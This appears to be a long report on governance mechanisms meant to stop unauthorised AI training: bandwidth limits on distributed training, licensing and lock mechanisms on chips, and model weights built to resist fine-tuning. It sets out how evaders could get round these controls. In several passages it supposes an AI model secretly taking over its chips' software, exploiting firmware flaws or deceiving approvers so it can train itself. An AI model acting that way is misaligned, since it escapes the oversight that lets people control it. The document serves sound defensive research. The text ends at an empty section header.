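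Each message is as large as a gradient, but the groups send messages far less often. In the first DiLoCo experiments, a model with 150 million weights lost only a little quality with up to 500 steps between exchanges. According to Scher and Thiergart, a later model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than with ordinary training at 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still at 500.

Engineers can also shrink the messages by sending each number in 4 or 8 bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. Streaming DiLoCo, a refinement, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, so the chips don't sit idle. Scher and Thiergart think that exchanging data a hundred times less often and compressing it a hundredfold would together cut traffic by a factor of about 10,000. For the model with 70 billion weights, the transfer time at 100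 MB/s would then fall from 23 minutes per step to an average of 0.14 seconds, so a limit that looks severe in the table would hardly slow the run.

Splitting a run this way still wastes some computation, because the groups' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. It naively extends that trend to 10,000 groups and gets a factor of 6. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state would willingly pay a 30% premium to spread a run over 20 sites, and a factor of 6 might not deter a state either.

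*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented large run, which trained a model of 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join or leave during the run. Participants trained for 30 steps at a time and then sent only 64 of every 4,096 weight changes, each as a 2-bit value with 12 bits for its position. That is about 2 GB per exchange, compared with 144 GB for an uncompressed gradient at 2 bytes per weight.

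On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so it is a weak baseline by now, and the two models also differ in their data and training methods. Still, at 6 operations per weight per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, nearly half of the draft treaty's ceiling.

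In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a model with 10 billion weights, participants computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging data, so their chips waited about 16% of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the finished model was about as capable as one trained in the usual way with a similar amount of computation.

Google's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets groups train without waiting for each other. A central server merges whatever updates have arrived and leaves out any group that has failed or fallen behind. According to a Blockchain News report on the company's announcement, Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Google DeepMind claims this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation.

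Other developers claim larger runs. 0G says its DiLoCoX method can train a model of 107 billion weights with 357 times less communication than ordinary averaging, but presents it as a framework, not a finished model. Macrocosmos claims training at a scale of 100 billion weights in its announcement of *Orion-100B*. Both companies are promoting their own technology, so their claims are weaker evidence than Covenant-72B, whose weights anyone can download and test.

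Epoch AI expects a shortage of chips, rather than slow links, to limit the size of training runs over the internet in the near future. As of late 2025, the largest of these runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. They were growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the largest runs overall, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade because volunteers and small companies cannot gather enough hardware. A treaty cannot rely on that shortage to restrain a state that already has a hundred thousand chips in limited groups. Only the slow links would limit the size of that state's runs.

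### How much a strict limit still costs

Scher and Thiergart had these methods in mind when they set their limit at 125 KB/s, or one megabit per second. The Google run used links at least 2,000 times faster. At 125 KB/s, a gradient of Llama 3.1 405B would take 18 hours to send even after hundredfold compression, while the 100 training steps between exchanges would take about 10 minutes. The run would therefore be about a hundred times slower. A smaller model would not help, because it would reduce the sending time and the computing time by the same proportion.

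An evader could cut the slowdown to about 21 times by training for 500 steps between exchanges. To spend no more time sending than computing, each group would have to train alone for around 10,000 steps, far more than the DiLoCo experiments have shown to work. Even the occasional fast connection for loading models would probably not help much, since each group could run nearly 28,000 steps in 48 hours.

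Covenant-72B's training run took more than 110,000 steps, with an exchange every 30. Under the limit, each participant would have needed about 22 months just to upload its changes. If the method had worked equally well with 500 steps between exchanges, the uploads would have taken 40 days. The strength of the limit thus depends heavily on the number of steps between exchanges, which researchers are trying to raise.

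An operator could also spread the layers of one model over many groups and send activations instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart work through a case with 128 groups and a model shaped to keep this traffic low. The limit would let through 12.5 tokens per second. Hundredfold compression would raise that to 1,250, which is still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama. Such compression is realistic. Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs over the internet, and Epoch AI says the company's methods shrink activations by up to 100 times.

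Scher and Thiergart expect the gap between gradients and text to narrow but not close, so governments can keep the limit useful by lowering it from time to time. There is little room to lower it, because the 85 KB/s they allow for a group's text is already two thirds of the limit they suggest, although compressing the text would free some space. The argument that slow links raise the cost of a large run therefore looks sound for now, but only for a limit close to the minimum that inference needs. A looser limit, such as 100 MB/s, would already be out of date.

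### What the limits leave open

Training inside a group remains unrestricted, and 128 chips are enough to do a lot of it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with one copy of the model on each group of 128 H100 GPUs, and each group processed about 21,000 tokens per second. At that rate, a single group could fine-tune the model on 100 million tokens in about 80 minutes. In a little over two days, it could perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft treaty requires supervision. It would take about seven and a half months to reach the ban at 10^24, and newer chips would get there sooner.

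The limit does hold back frontier runs, since one of 10^26 operations would take the same group about 60 years. But the treaty's ceiling is a hundred times lower, and slow links between groups of this size would not stop a single group from exceeding it. Several groups could also work together despite the slowdown. If each ran a hundred times slower, a thousand groups would do the work of about ten unrestricted ones, although they would lose some of that by splitting the run so many ways.

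Limiting chips to smaller groups would enforce the training ceiling better. Outside monitored sites, Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Governments could apply the same limit on group size inside monitored data centres and still allow large models to run, since around ten chips can hold one, but inference would be less efficient. Training small models and most fine-tuning would also remain possible, because 16 chips could perform 10^22 operations in under three weeks.

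The limits barely affect adapter training. The adapter described earlier for an 8-billion-weight model has a gradient of only 62 MB. Even at 125 KB/s, a group could send that uncompressed in about eight minutes, and groups that exchanged it only every few hundred steps would lose little time.

The limits are also based on the assumption that most of the work in training is changing weights. Scher and Thiergart note that developers might eventually use most of their computation to generate training data, which is ordinary inference and which slow links would not restrict. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, already shifts computation toward generating data.

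The limits would stop an AI model acting alone from secretly combining thousands of chips for a large run. But a group of chips big enough to run the model efficiently is often big enough to fine-tune it. If the model gained control of the software on its own 128 chips, it could train a copy of itself there without sending gradients over the slow link.

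## The case for chips that refuse training without permission

A model that controls the software on the chips it runs on can train there, even if the links to other chips are slow. To prevent this, several researchers propose adding a lock to general-purpose chips so that they run only what an authority has approved, perhaps a national regulator or a treaty's inspection body. The lock would sit in a part of the chip that neither the owner nor any program on the chip can rewrite.

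This arrangement is easier to change than a model wired into silicon. A new model could run on the old chips the day it was approved, and a developer with permission could retrain a faulty one. The authority could also tighten its rules when researchers found a new training method. However, preventing unauthorized training would depend entirely on the lock and on whoever holds the keys.

### From a key in the chip to a permitted program

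The lock relies on digital signatures. The authority keeps a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. It signs a file with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the authority signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A chip that contains the public key can therefore verify an approved file without contacting anyone.

The full chain has four steps:

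1. The factory puts a key into the chip permanently.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls what the hardware will do. It starts only if the manufacturer signed that firmware.
3. The chip compares the firmware's version number with a counter that can only go up, and rejects anything older. Without this step, an early release that had a valid signature but lacked the new rules would still be acceptable.
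4. Before any work begins, the firmware checks for permission, either a licence for the chip or a signature on the program.

The first three steps already exist in some form. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes keys that Nvidia fuses into its H100 during manufacture, and Nvidia's product brief for one version of that chip mentions signed firmware and protection against old versions. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this protection is secure enough to enforce an international agreement, so new chips might be necessary. The fourth step is new, and the proposals differ mainly in what it checks.

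### Allow lists and disallow lists

An allow list names the programs a chip may run and excludes everything else. Scher and Thiergart give "Inference on the Llama 70B model on a DGX H100 server" as an example entry (a DGX is a server with eight GPUs). The authority would examine the exact code for that task and sign it, so the chip would only have to check the signature, not work out what the code does. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as medium and expect development to take two to five years.

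The drawback is that the list would need many entries. If the authority approved 50 models on 10 kinds of server, it would have to examine 500 programs, and examine programs again whenever engineers made them faster or fixed bugs. During a halt in AI development the list would grow slowly, but in today's industry it would be out of date within weeks.

A disallow list permits everything except certain operations, such as backpropagation. This would be far more convenient for chip owners, who could keep writing whatever software they liked. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as low, estimate it would take 2 to 15 years, and say it "may be impossible".

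Training is difficult to block because it uses the same arithmetic as inference. In the two-weight layer, inference computed 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 1, and the backward pass computed −1 × (2, 1) and −1 × (0.5, −1). These are all multiplications and additions, and nothing in the numbers marks them as inputs, weights or errors. In a full-size network, all three computations are matrix products, so a chip that blocked matrix products could not run the model either. The lock would have to recognise training from the pattern of the whole program.

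Scher and Thiergart think enforcing a disallow list would probably mean replacing today's AI software with approved libraries and preventing developers from writing code outside them. A disallow list enforced this way would be close to an allow list and would lose most of its convenience.

They also consider rules about scale, such as a ban on training that uses more than 16 GPUs at once, and a system in which a verifier signs each job before it starts. They rate both as medium, with two to five years of development. A chip enforcing a rule about scale still has to recognise training, although the rule could leave small experiments alone. Signing each job moves that task from the chip to the verifier, who may need extensive access to a company's algorithms to judge what a job does.

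Another approach is to detect training by the changes it makes to the weights in memory, instead of by its arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart rate this as medium, with less than three years of development, but say it is unclear how anyone would implement it or how reliable it would be. Memory also changes constantly during inference as the cache for the conversation grows, and operators have good reasons to replace one model with another. A monitor would have to distinguish weights from other data, and training from legitimate changes.

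Monitoring would probably be easier alongside an allow list. The authority could publish a hash of each approved model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does. A chip could then compute the fingerprint of the weights in its memory and compare it with the published one. This check would also catch training without backpropagation, like the experiment in which a model edited its own weights, because it detects changes to the weights however they are made. Adapters would need a separate rule, because training them leaves the main weights unchanged.

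### Licences that meter a chip's use

Two 2024 reports, by Onni Aarne and colleagues and by Kulp and colleagues, proposed offline licensing, in which AI chips stop working unless they have a current licence from a regulator. This method doesn't require determining what a chip is computing. The licence is a small file that can be delivered by any route, including on a physical drive, so the chip needs no internet connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal version that could be added to existing chips through a firmware update.

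Each licence contains the identity of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time the chip's circuits. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. When the chip starts, it checks the signature and the chip's identity, and checks that the serial number is higher than any it has accepted before. It then records the serial number and counts down the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops computing until it receives another licence.

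These chips shut down unless they receive a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that no other kind of remote off-switch is reliable, because an owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop. The owner could also block a licence, but the chip would then shut down.

Petrie estimates that engineers could develop a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. This is a rough guess, since the internal designs of AI chips are not public. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed on-chip metering among the mechanisms that require research and development.

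One practical problem is that the chip needs somewhere secure to record the licences it has used. Petrie suggests using fuses that a chip can burn but not restore, and guesses that tens or hundreds may be available. With 100 fuses and one licence per fuse, each licence would have to last at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years. If the regulator stopped issuing licences in an emergency, some chips would keep working for that long.

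The meter does not distinguish training from inference. Petrie says the design is meant to enable or disable a chip, not to control what it does. In the version by Kulp and colleagues, a chip without a licence slows to 1% of its normal speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would give each chip a quota of arithmetic operations instead of clock cycles. Neither change would let the meter detect what kind of work the chip is doing. With a year of licensed time, an H100 could perform roughly 10^22 training operations, the level at which the MIRI draft treaty begins to require supervision.

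A regulator can withhold licences to stop training on smuggled chips, by companies it has turned down, or on all chips at once. But an AI model could still train itself on chips whose owner has a valid licence, until somebody notices and the regulator refuses to renew that licence.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

A check in firmware is a single point of failure. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the check over thousands of "security blocks", small circuits scattered across the chip. Each block controls a simple function the chip needs, such as part of an addition or a switch that routes data.

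To get permission, a block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authority. The authority signs it and sends it back as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's results become useless. A licence works only for the random number that produced it, so nobody can use it twice. The public key sits in mask ROM, so software cannot replace it, and the main design stores no secret on the chip that a thief could extract.

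A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. In computer security, the defender usually has to stop every attack, while the attacker needs only one success. Petrie argues that using many blocks reverses this disadvantage, because an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits beside them. A chip could also mix several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock them all.

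Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret project with a budget of about a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Stopping a state is a more ambitious goal. Circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers are standard, but the complete security block exists only as a design, and it can only go into new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

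The blocks make the licence much harder to evade but no more selective, because they count operations and cannot detect what those operations are for.

### A secure processor beside each chip

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a more flexible lock, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a much smaller secure processor, and everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through that processor. The secure processor could inspect the instructions and data, encrypt what leaves and block anything that breaks the rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism to destroy the AI chip, for example by burning fuses throughout its circuits.

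In principle, the secure processor could distinguish training from inference. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. If two chips each use 10^18 operations to compute a gradient, the weights updated with their combined gradients carry a receipt for at least 2 × 10^18 operations. A secure processor could add up the receipts back to the initial random weights to calculate the size of the whole run, and block an update that would exceed the limit. Receipts could also record which training methods a developer used, or show that a set of chips did no AI work in a given month.

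The same processor could protect finished models. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only chips with secure processors can read them, and those processors could block unapproved changes to the weights. People could then run the model freely but not fine-tune it.

The rules would be difficult to write. Developers would have to describe their programs in a form the secure processor can analyse, and a regulator would have to write software able to judge any program someone might invent later. Petrie and colleagues accept that this is a serious engineering challenge, and that some kinds of model would partly escape a limit on size. A rule against training in general would face the same problem as a disallow list. Using the secure processor to enforce an allow list would be much easier, and Petrie and colleagues suggest lifting other restrictions when a chip runs a signed program, such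 as inference on a model known to be safe.

Some of the parts exist. IBM sells cryptographic processors in enclosures certified at the highest level of the US government's standard. AI chips give off far more heat, but Petrie and colleagues calculate that a 700-watt chip cooled through two centimetres of copper would be 42 °C hotter than the outside of the enclosure, which the chip could tolerate. They also estimate that encrypting all traffic between chips would take about 3% of an H100's computing power.

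In August 2024, a proof of concept was being built from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 per unit, though it was not meant to meet all the security requirements. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that chipmakers could speed up development by building the mechanism into their products. Scher and Thiergart give flexHEGs a medium rating and estimate two to five years of development, but think one version could be ready to fit to existing chips sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no published work has yet addressed how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic went through a second processor.

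| Proposal | What exists | What is only designed | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware (Petrie) | Signed firmware and protection against old versions, as on the H100 | The licence check | Total running time |
| Embedded off-switch (Petrie) | Standard circuits for signatures and random numbers | The security blocks and any chip that contains them | Total operations |
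| FlexHEG (Petrie and colleagues) | Secure enclosures for smaller processors; work on a proof of concept in 2024 | A secure version for AI chips, and software to judge programs | Potentially the kind of work as well as the amount |

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to block one kind of computation on a general-purpose chip. In early 2021, people were buying graphics cards in large numbers to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid them for repeating a certain calculation quickly. On 18 February, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that Nvidia would make the forthcoming GeForce RTX 3060 worse at mining so that more of the cards would go to gamers. The driver, the software through which a computer operates the card, would "detect specific attributes" of Ethereum's algorithm and cut mining speed by about 50%, according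 to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Limits RTX 3060 Hash Rate*. Nvidia launched a separate line of processors for miners at the same time.

The limiter combined changes to the hardware, the card's start-up firmware and the driver, but Nvidia disabled it by accident. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, the company released a developer driver containing internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. Some mining programs also defeated the limiter on later cards. Murtaza (2022), in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter*, reports that a new driver restored the limit in May 2022, though not in a foolproof way.

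Nvidia dropped the limiter in October 2022, almost 20 months after announcing it. In PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, the mining speed of an RTX 3080 Ti rose from 75 million to over 103 million calculations per second with the new driver. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that Nvidia did not mention the change in its release notes, and suggests that the company may have wanted to clear unsold stock. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* notes that Ethereum no longer needed mining by then, so the limiter had little left to prevent.

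This history counts against disallow lists in particular. Nvidia had to recognise only one public algorithm with distinctive features, on its own hardware and drivers, and the block still failed repeatedly. Training is much harder to recognise because it has no fixed form and developers keep inventing new methods. Petrie expects a licence meter to be simpler to build than the limiter because it doesn't need to distinguish one kind of work from another.

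A licence meter could also fail through an accident like Nvidia's, because a chip that accepts any release its manufacturer has signed will accept a flawed one. Petrie acknowledges that such a release could leave a chip unlocked indefinitely if its owner never installs a later version. He recommends testing every release thoroughly and, when someone finds a flaw, issuing a new version that raises the counter so that the flawed one no longer works.

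### Tampering, abuse and ownership

The most obvious objection is that owners will tamper with the lock. O'Gara and colleagues warn that security components that now protect ordinary business data would become much more attractive targets if governments relied on them to control AI, and that a successful attack could do much more harm. Such components have a mixed record. For example, researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's SGX, which is meant to protect programs even from the machine's owner.

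Supporters reply that a lock doesn't have to be perfect. Petrie concedes that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version but thinks they might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart think firmware licences are very unlikely to hold against a state, but could be effective when combined with security cameras that would show inspectors any tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends judging these mechanisms by the standard of nuclear inspections, which aim to make cheating visible, so a lock on a state's chips would only have to make training detectable.

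An AI model acting alone could not tamper with the hardware, but it could look for flaws in the firmware or try to deceive the people who approve programs. The quality of the firmware and the approval process therefore matters more against such a model than the strength of the enclosure.

Another objection is that governments would abuse the power to switch off chips. Whoever can withhold licences can shut down a rival's data centres, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states will find this unacceptable. Petrie and colleagues propose that a chip accept new rules only if a certain number of parties have signed them, so that no government could impose rules alone. They would also publish the whole design for anyone to check, use it only in data-centre chips, and let no information leave without the owner's knowledge. They think that without such chips, states that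 come to see AI as a security threat would resort to much more intrusive inspections and surveillance.

Nobody has built a system of shared control in which several governments must approve a training run, and it is unclear what should happen if one of them does not answer. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that owners could always return to a basic set of rules that limits only how many chips work together. This would protect owners from oppressive updates, but it would give them a permanent way out of any ban on small-scale training.

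Finally, a licensing requirement could conflict with the rights of people who have already paid for their chips. Nvidia avoided this conflict in 2021 by limiting only new cards, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. A regulator could not exempt existing chips, because Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that there were already a few million high-performance AI chips in the world. Petrie suggests that governments could require owners to install the licensing firmware. If that proved impossible, the American agency that runs export controls could presume approval of future chip purchases only for owners who had installed it, and owners who refused might also lose their warranty. He argues that the burden on owners would be modest, since most AI chips belong to large companies that could automate their licence requests. Chipmakers might welcome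 the system if it allowed them to sell to customers whom export controls now exclude.

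## The case for weights that resist further training

All the proposals so far depend on control over chips, but millions of AI chips are already in use. Some researchers want to put the barrier in the model instead. Before releasing a model, its developer would alter the weights so that the model runs normally on any machine but hardly improves when someone trains it further. Unlike weights fixed in silicon, these weights could still change, but useful changes would take too much time or money to be worthwhile.

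Most of this research concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. After release, the developer cannot recall the model or see what people do with it, and a short fine-tuning run on harmful examples can undo its safety training.

Some locks therefore aim to block only harmful fine-tuning, such as training on how to make biological weapons, while letting people adapt the model to their own work. Barnett and colleagues, who list "non-fine-tunable models" among the tools for a halt, also mean models that nobody can fine-tune to unlock new dangerous abilities. Other locks aim to block all fine-tuning. Only this broader kind could stop an AI system from improving itself, because the system would probably train on mathematics and code, as its legitimate users would.

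Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) define the broader goal in the Apple paper *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*. A locked model must be almost as good as the original at every task, but training it to any given level of performance must take several times as many GPU-hours as training the original, counting failed attempts. They assume that the attacker knows exactly how the lock works but has far less computing power than it would take to train a comparable model from scratch or to copy this one from its outputs. They concede that no lock can hold against an attacker with more computing power than that, so even a perfect lock could only make training uneconomic.

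### Steep directions and small steps

Many locks try to limit the size of the steps that training can take. The largest workable step depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how fast its slope changes as the weights move. In the two-weight layer with the input (2, 1), the curvature is 2² + 1² = 5. A step size of 0.1 halved the error each time because each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A step size of 0.2 would remove the error in one step. Above 0.4, each step overshoots the right answer by more than the previous error, so the error grows. With a step size of 0.5, the output would go from 0 to 2.5 and then to −1.25, moving further from the right answer of 1 each time.

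A developer can increase the curvature without changing what the model does. Suppose she divides both weights by 100 and adds a second layer that multiplies the result by 100. The outputs stay the same, but a small change to a weight in the first layer now affects the output 100 times as much. The curvature rises by a factor of 100², or 10,000, and the largest stable step falls from 0.4 to 0.00004. If the rest of the network trains with that smaller step size, its weights will barely change.

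*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for how curvature slows training. For ordinary gradient descent, the recommended step size is 1/L, where L is an upper limit on the curvature. Even with the fastest possible method that uses only gradients, the number of steps needed to guarantee a given result grows with the square root of L. If L were 10,000 times as large, that guarantee would require about 100 times as many steps.

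The same paper considers two other ways to slow training and finds little promise in either. A developer could try to leave the model at a point where no small change to the weights improves it, but such points are rare in large networks and very hard to find. She could also try to move the weights far from any useful setting, but a pre-trained model is already close to good settings for most tasks, which is why fine-tuning takes so little compute.

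### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Another approach is to rehearse the attack. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *PATRONUS*, describe a version for models that turn text into images:

1. A program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for a few steps on forbidden images, using one of several training recipes.
2. After each step, it measures how well the copy produces forbidden images.
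3. It adjusts the original model so that copies trained in this way do worse.
4. It also trains the original on harmless images to preserve its normal abilities, then starts again.

Each step of gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest from their current values. The defence's training loop searches for starting weights from which these steps do not produce the result an attacker wants. *PATRONUS* reports that its protected model still failed to produce recognisable unsafe images after 500 fine-tuning steps, while two earlier defences failed after about two and ten steps.

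The best-known locks of this type date from 2024. *SOPHON* (2024) tested a lock on seven restricted tasks and six kinds of network. Fine-tuning the protected models reportedly took about as much work as training from scratch, or more, with five optimisers. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a lock meant to stop language models from relearning weapons knowledge or ceasing to refuse harmful requests. Its conclusion calls TAR the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks in the paper's own tests.

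Rehearsing attacks covers only the training recipes included in the rehearsal, and a different step size takes training along a different path. Sakamoto and colleagues add that the approach is self-defeating, since the defender must use gradient descent to find weights from which gradient descent fails. They tested a simple version on a small network that reads handwritten digits, aiming to preserve its outputs while either making its loss more curved or moving its weights further from their starting point. They tried 29 ways of balancing these goals, each at three step sizes, and no run achieved both. Yet rescaling layers, as in the example with the factor of 100, immediately produces weights that resist training.

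### A hidden subnetwork

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build resistance to further training into a model during its first training run. During a 500-step warm-up, the developer identifies the 70% of weights with the largest gradients. The list of these weights is called the mask. After the warm-up, training changes only the weights in the mask. The other 30% keep their random starting values but are still used in every forward pass. The developer publishes all the weights but keeps the mask secret.

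Anyone without the mask will normally fine-tune every weight. The 70% that were trained have settled where small changes do little damage. But the model never adapted to changes in the other 30%, and the loss is supposed to curve steeply in those directions. With a step size of η, moving those weights adds a penalty proportional to η². Someone with the mask can avoid this penalty by leaving those weights fixed.

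This argument doesn't explain why small steps should fail. If the step size falls tenfold, the penalty falls a hundredfold, while the progress from following the gradient falls only tenfold, so a small enough step should still improve the model. Wang and colleagues answer with an experiment that found a similar gap at three common step sizes, usually called learning rates. Training for longer didn't close the gap either.

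The lock was tested on GPT-2 and a model with 1.1 billion weights, each fine-tuned on the full training sets of GLUE, a collection of language tests. Without the lock, the larger model's average over the nine scores in the paper rose from 38 to 69. With the lock, it rose from 42 to 60, so the lock removed less than half of the gain. Fine-tuning with adapters gave similar results, 66 without the lock and 59 with it.

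These tests cannot establish how much the lock impairs normal use. The larger model's first training run covered only about 164 million tokens, and before fine-tuning both versions scored around 50% on several tests with two possible answers, about the same as guessing, so they had little ability for the lock to damage. It is also uncertain whether the mask would stay secret. Wang and colleagues argue that the gradients of the two groups of weights overlap too much to tell the groups apart, but Sakamoto and colleagues suspect that the sizes of the weights, or the curvature, could reveal the mask.

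### Layers that are cheap to run but costly to train

Sakamoto and colleagues propose DLR-Lock, a lock that needs no secret. It greatly increases the number of activations that backpropagation has to store. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which processes every token separately using a few large tables of weights. DLR-Lock replaces each MLP with a long chain of thin layers that has about as many weights in total.

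In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba with 600 million weights, each chain has 141 links. Each link reduces 1,024 numbers to 32, applies a simple operation, expands them back to 1,024 and adds the result to its input. The developer first trains each chain to imitate the MLP it replaces, then trains all the chains together to reproduce the original model's outputs.

A forward pass needs only the latest 1,024 numbers, but backpropagation needs those from every link. In theory, this increases the memory for activations in these blocks by a factor of about 1,024/32, or 32. An attacker can recompute the activations instead of storing them, so memory alone is a weak barrier. But the lock also slows the backward pass. During inference, a well-written program can keep the 1,024 numbers on the chip from one link to the next, whereas during training it must write them to memory and fetch them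 later. Training only an adapter doesn't avoid this, because the error signal still has to pass back through every chain.

Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the locked and unlocked versions of Qwen3-0.6B on 41 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, with four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. The unlocked model reached a loss of 2.34 and the locked one 2.50. At the highest rate, the locked model's training became unstable and failed. The unlocked model matched the locked model's best result with about a fifth of the data. In a version with 1.7 billion weights, it needed a tenth. An attacker who trained adapters on the locked model got the loss no lower than 2.64.

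They also locked models that they had trained themselves. For their largest, with 8 billion weights, the cost of reaching the same result depended on the task:

| Fine-tuning task | Training data needed, relative to the unlocked model | Time needed, relative to the unlocked model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 2.4 times | 40 times |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.6 times | 28 times |
| Computer code | 1.6 times | 27 times |
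| Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative | About the same | 15 times |

The times are upper estimates, since they come from unoptimised software and include slow forward passes that could be sped up. Mathematics and code are probably the tasks that matter most for an AI system trying to improve itself, and on those tasks the lock mainly makes training take longer. On code, the locked model ended up about as good as the unlocked one, with any difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

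In another experiment, Sakamoto and colleagues replaced each MLP with a single wide layer instead of a long chain, and the model's loss on Wikipedia articles levelled off at the same value. The long chain therefore accounts for the extra time and memory but not for the worse result. They attribute the worse result to a mismatch between the new layers and training recipes designed for the old ones. If they are right, someone may find a recipe that suits the new layers.

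The lock also made the Qwen3 models worse at normal use. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the version with 600 million weights fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, and the version with 8 billion fell from 73.0% to 58.1%. That is a large loss for a lock meant to let people keep using a good model. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute part of the loss to using different data from the model's original training, and part to using too little computation on the larger model. Their own models, which they locked with matching data, lost at most 2.9 percentage points on any test. But those models already scored close to chance on MMLU, so their scores there could not fall much. The locked 8-billion-weight Qwen model also took 22% longer to process a text of about 33,000 tokens, and more than twice as long to process the same amount split into many short texts.

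### Blocking the gradient for chosen inputs

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to block training only on harmful examples. They add two parts after the model's last layer. The first receives h, the list of numbers that represents a token at that point, and computes (hWhᵀ)h, where W is a fixed table of numbers. Since hWhᵀ is a single number, this part only stretches or shrinks h. The second part undoes the change so that the model's answers stay the same.

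The developer chooses W so that hW = 0 for a set of harmful examples. Every term of the gradient passing through the first part contains hW or hWᵀ, which are equal here, so the gradient is zero for those examples and the earlier layers learn nothing from them.

For example, to block h = (2, 1), the developer can build W from the direction (1, −2), because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. The bracket is then (h₁ − 2h₂)², which is 0 for the blocked input and 4 for a harmless input such as (2, 0). The first part therefore turns (2, 0) into (8, 0), and the second part turns that back into (2, 0).

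In the example, the first part outputs (0, 0) for the blocked input, so the second part cannot restore it. Wherever the two parts cancel exactly, the chain rule makes them cancel in the backward pass too, and the gradient gets through. In practice, Huang and colleagues use a gate that stops the gradient whenever hW is close enough to zero. Someone who controls the training code could presumably remove this gate.

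Huang and colleagues exclude that attack. They assume that the developer protects the added parts, for instance by encryption, and that the attacker has one GPU with 80 GB of memory and about 100 harmful examples. Under those conditions, fine-tuning left the rate of harmful answers close to its level before release in six combinations of models and data. On BeaverTails, a collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers, stronger protection interfered more with useful training. A secure processor beside the chip could protect the added parts, but the defense would then depend on special hardware again. Even if this kind of protection worked perfectly, it would still let a model train itself on mathematics.

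### Durability tests

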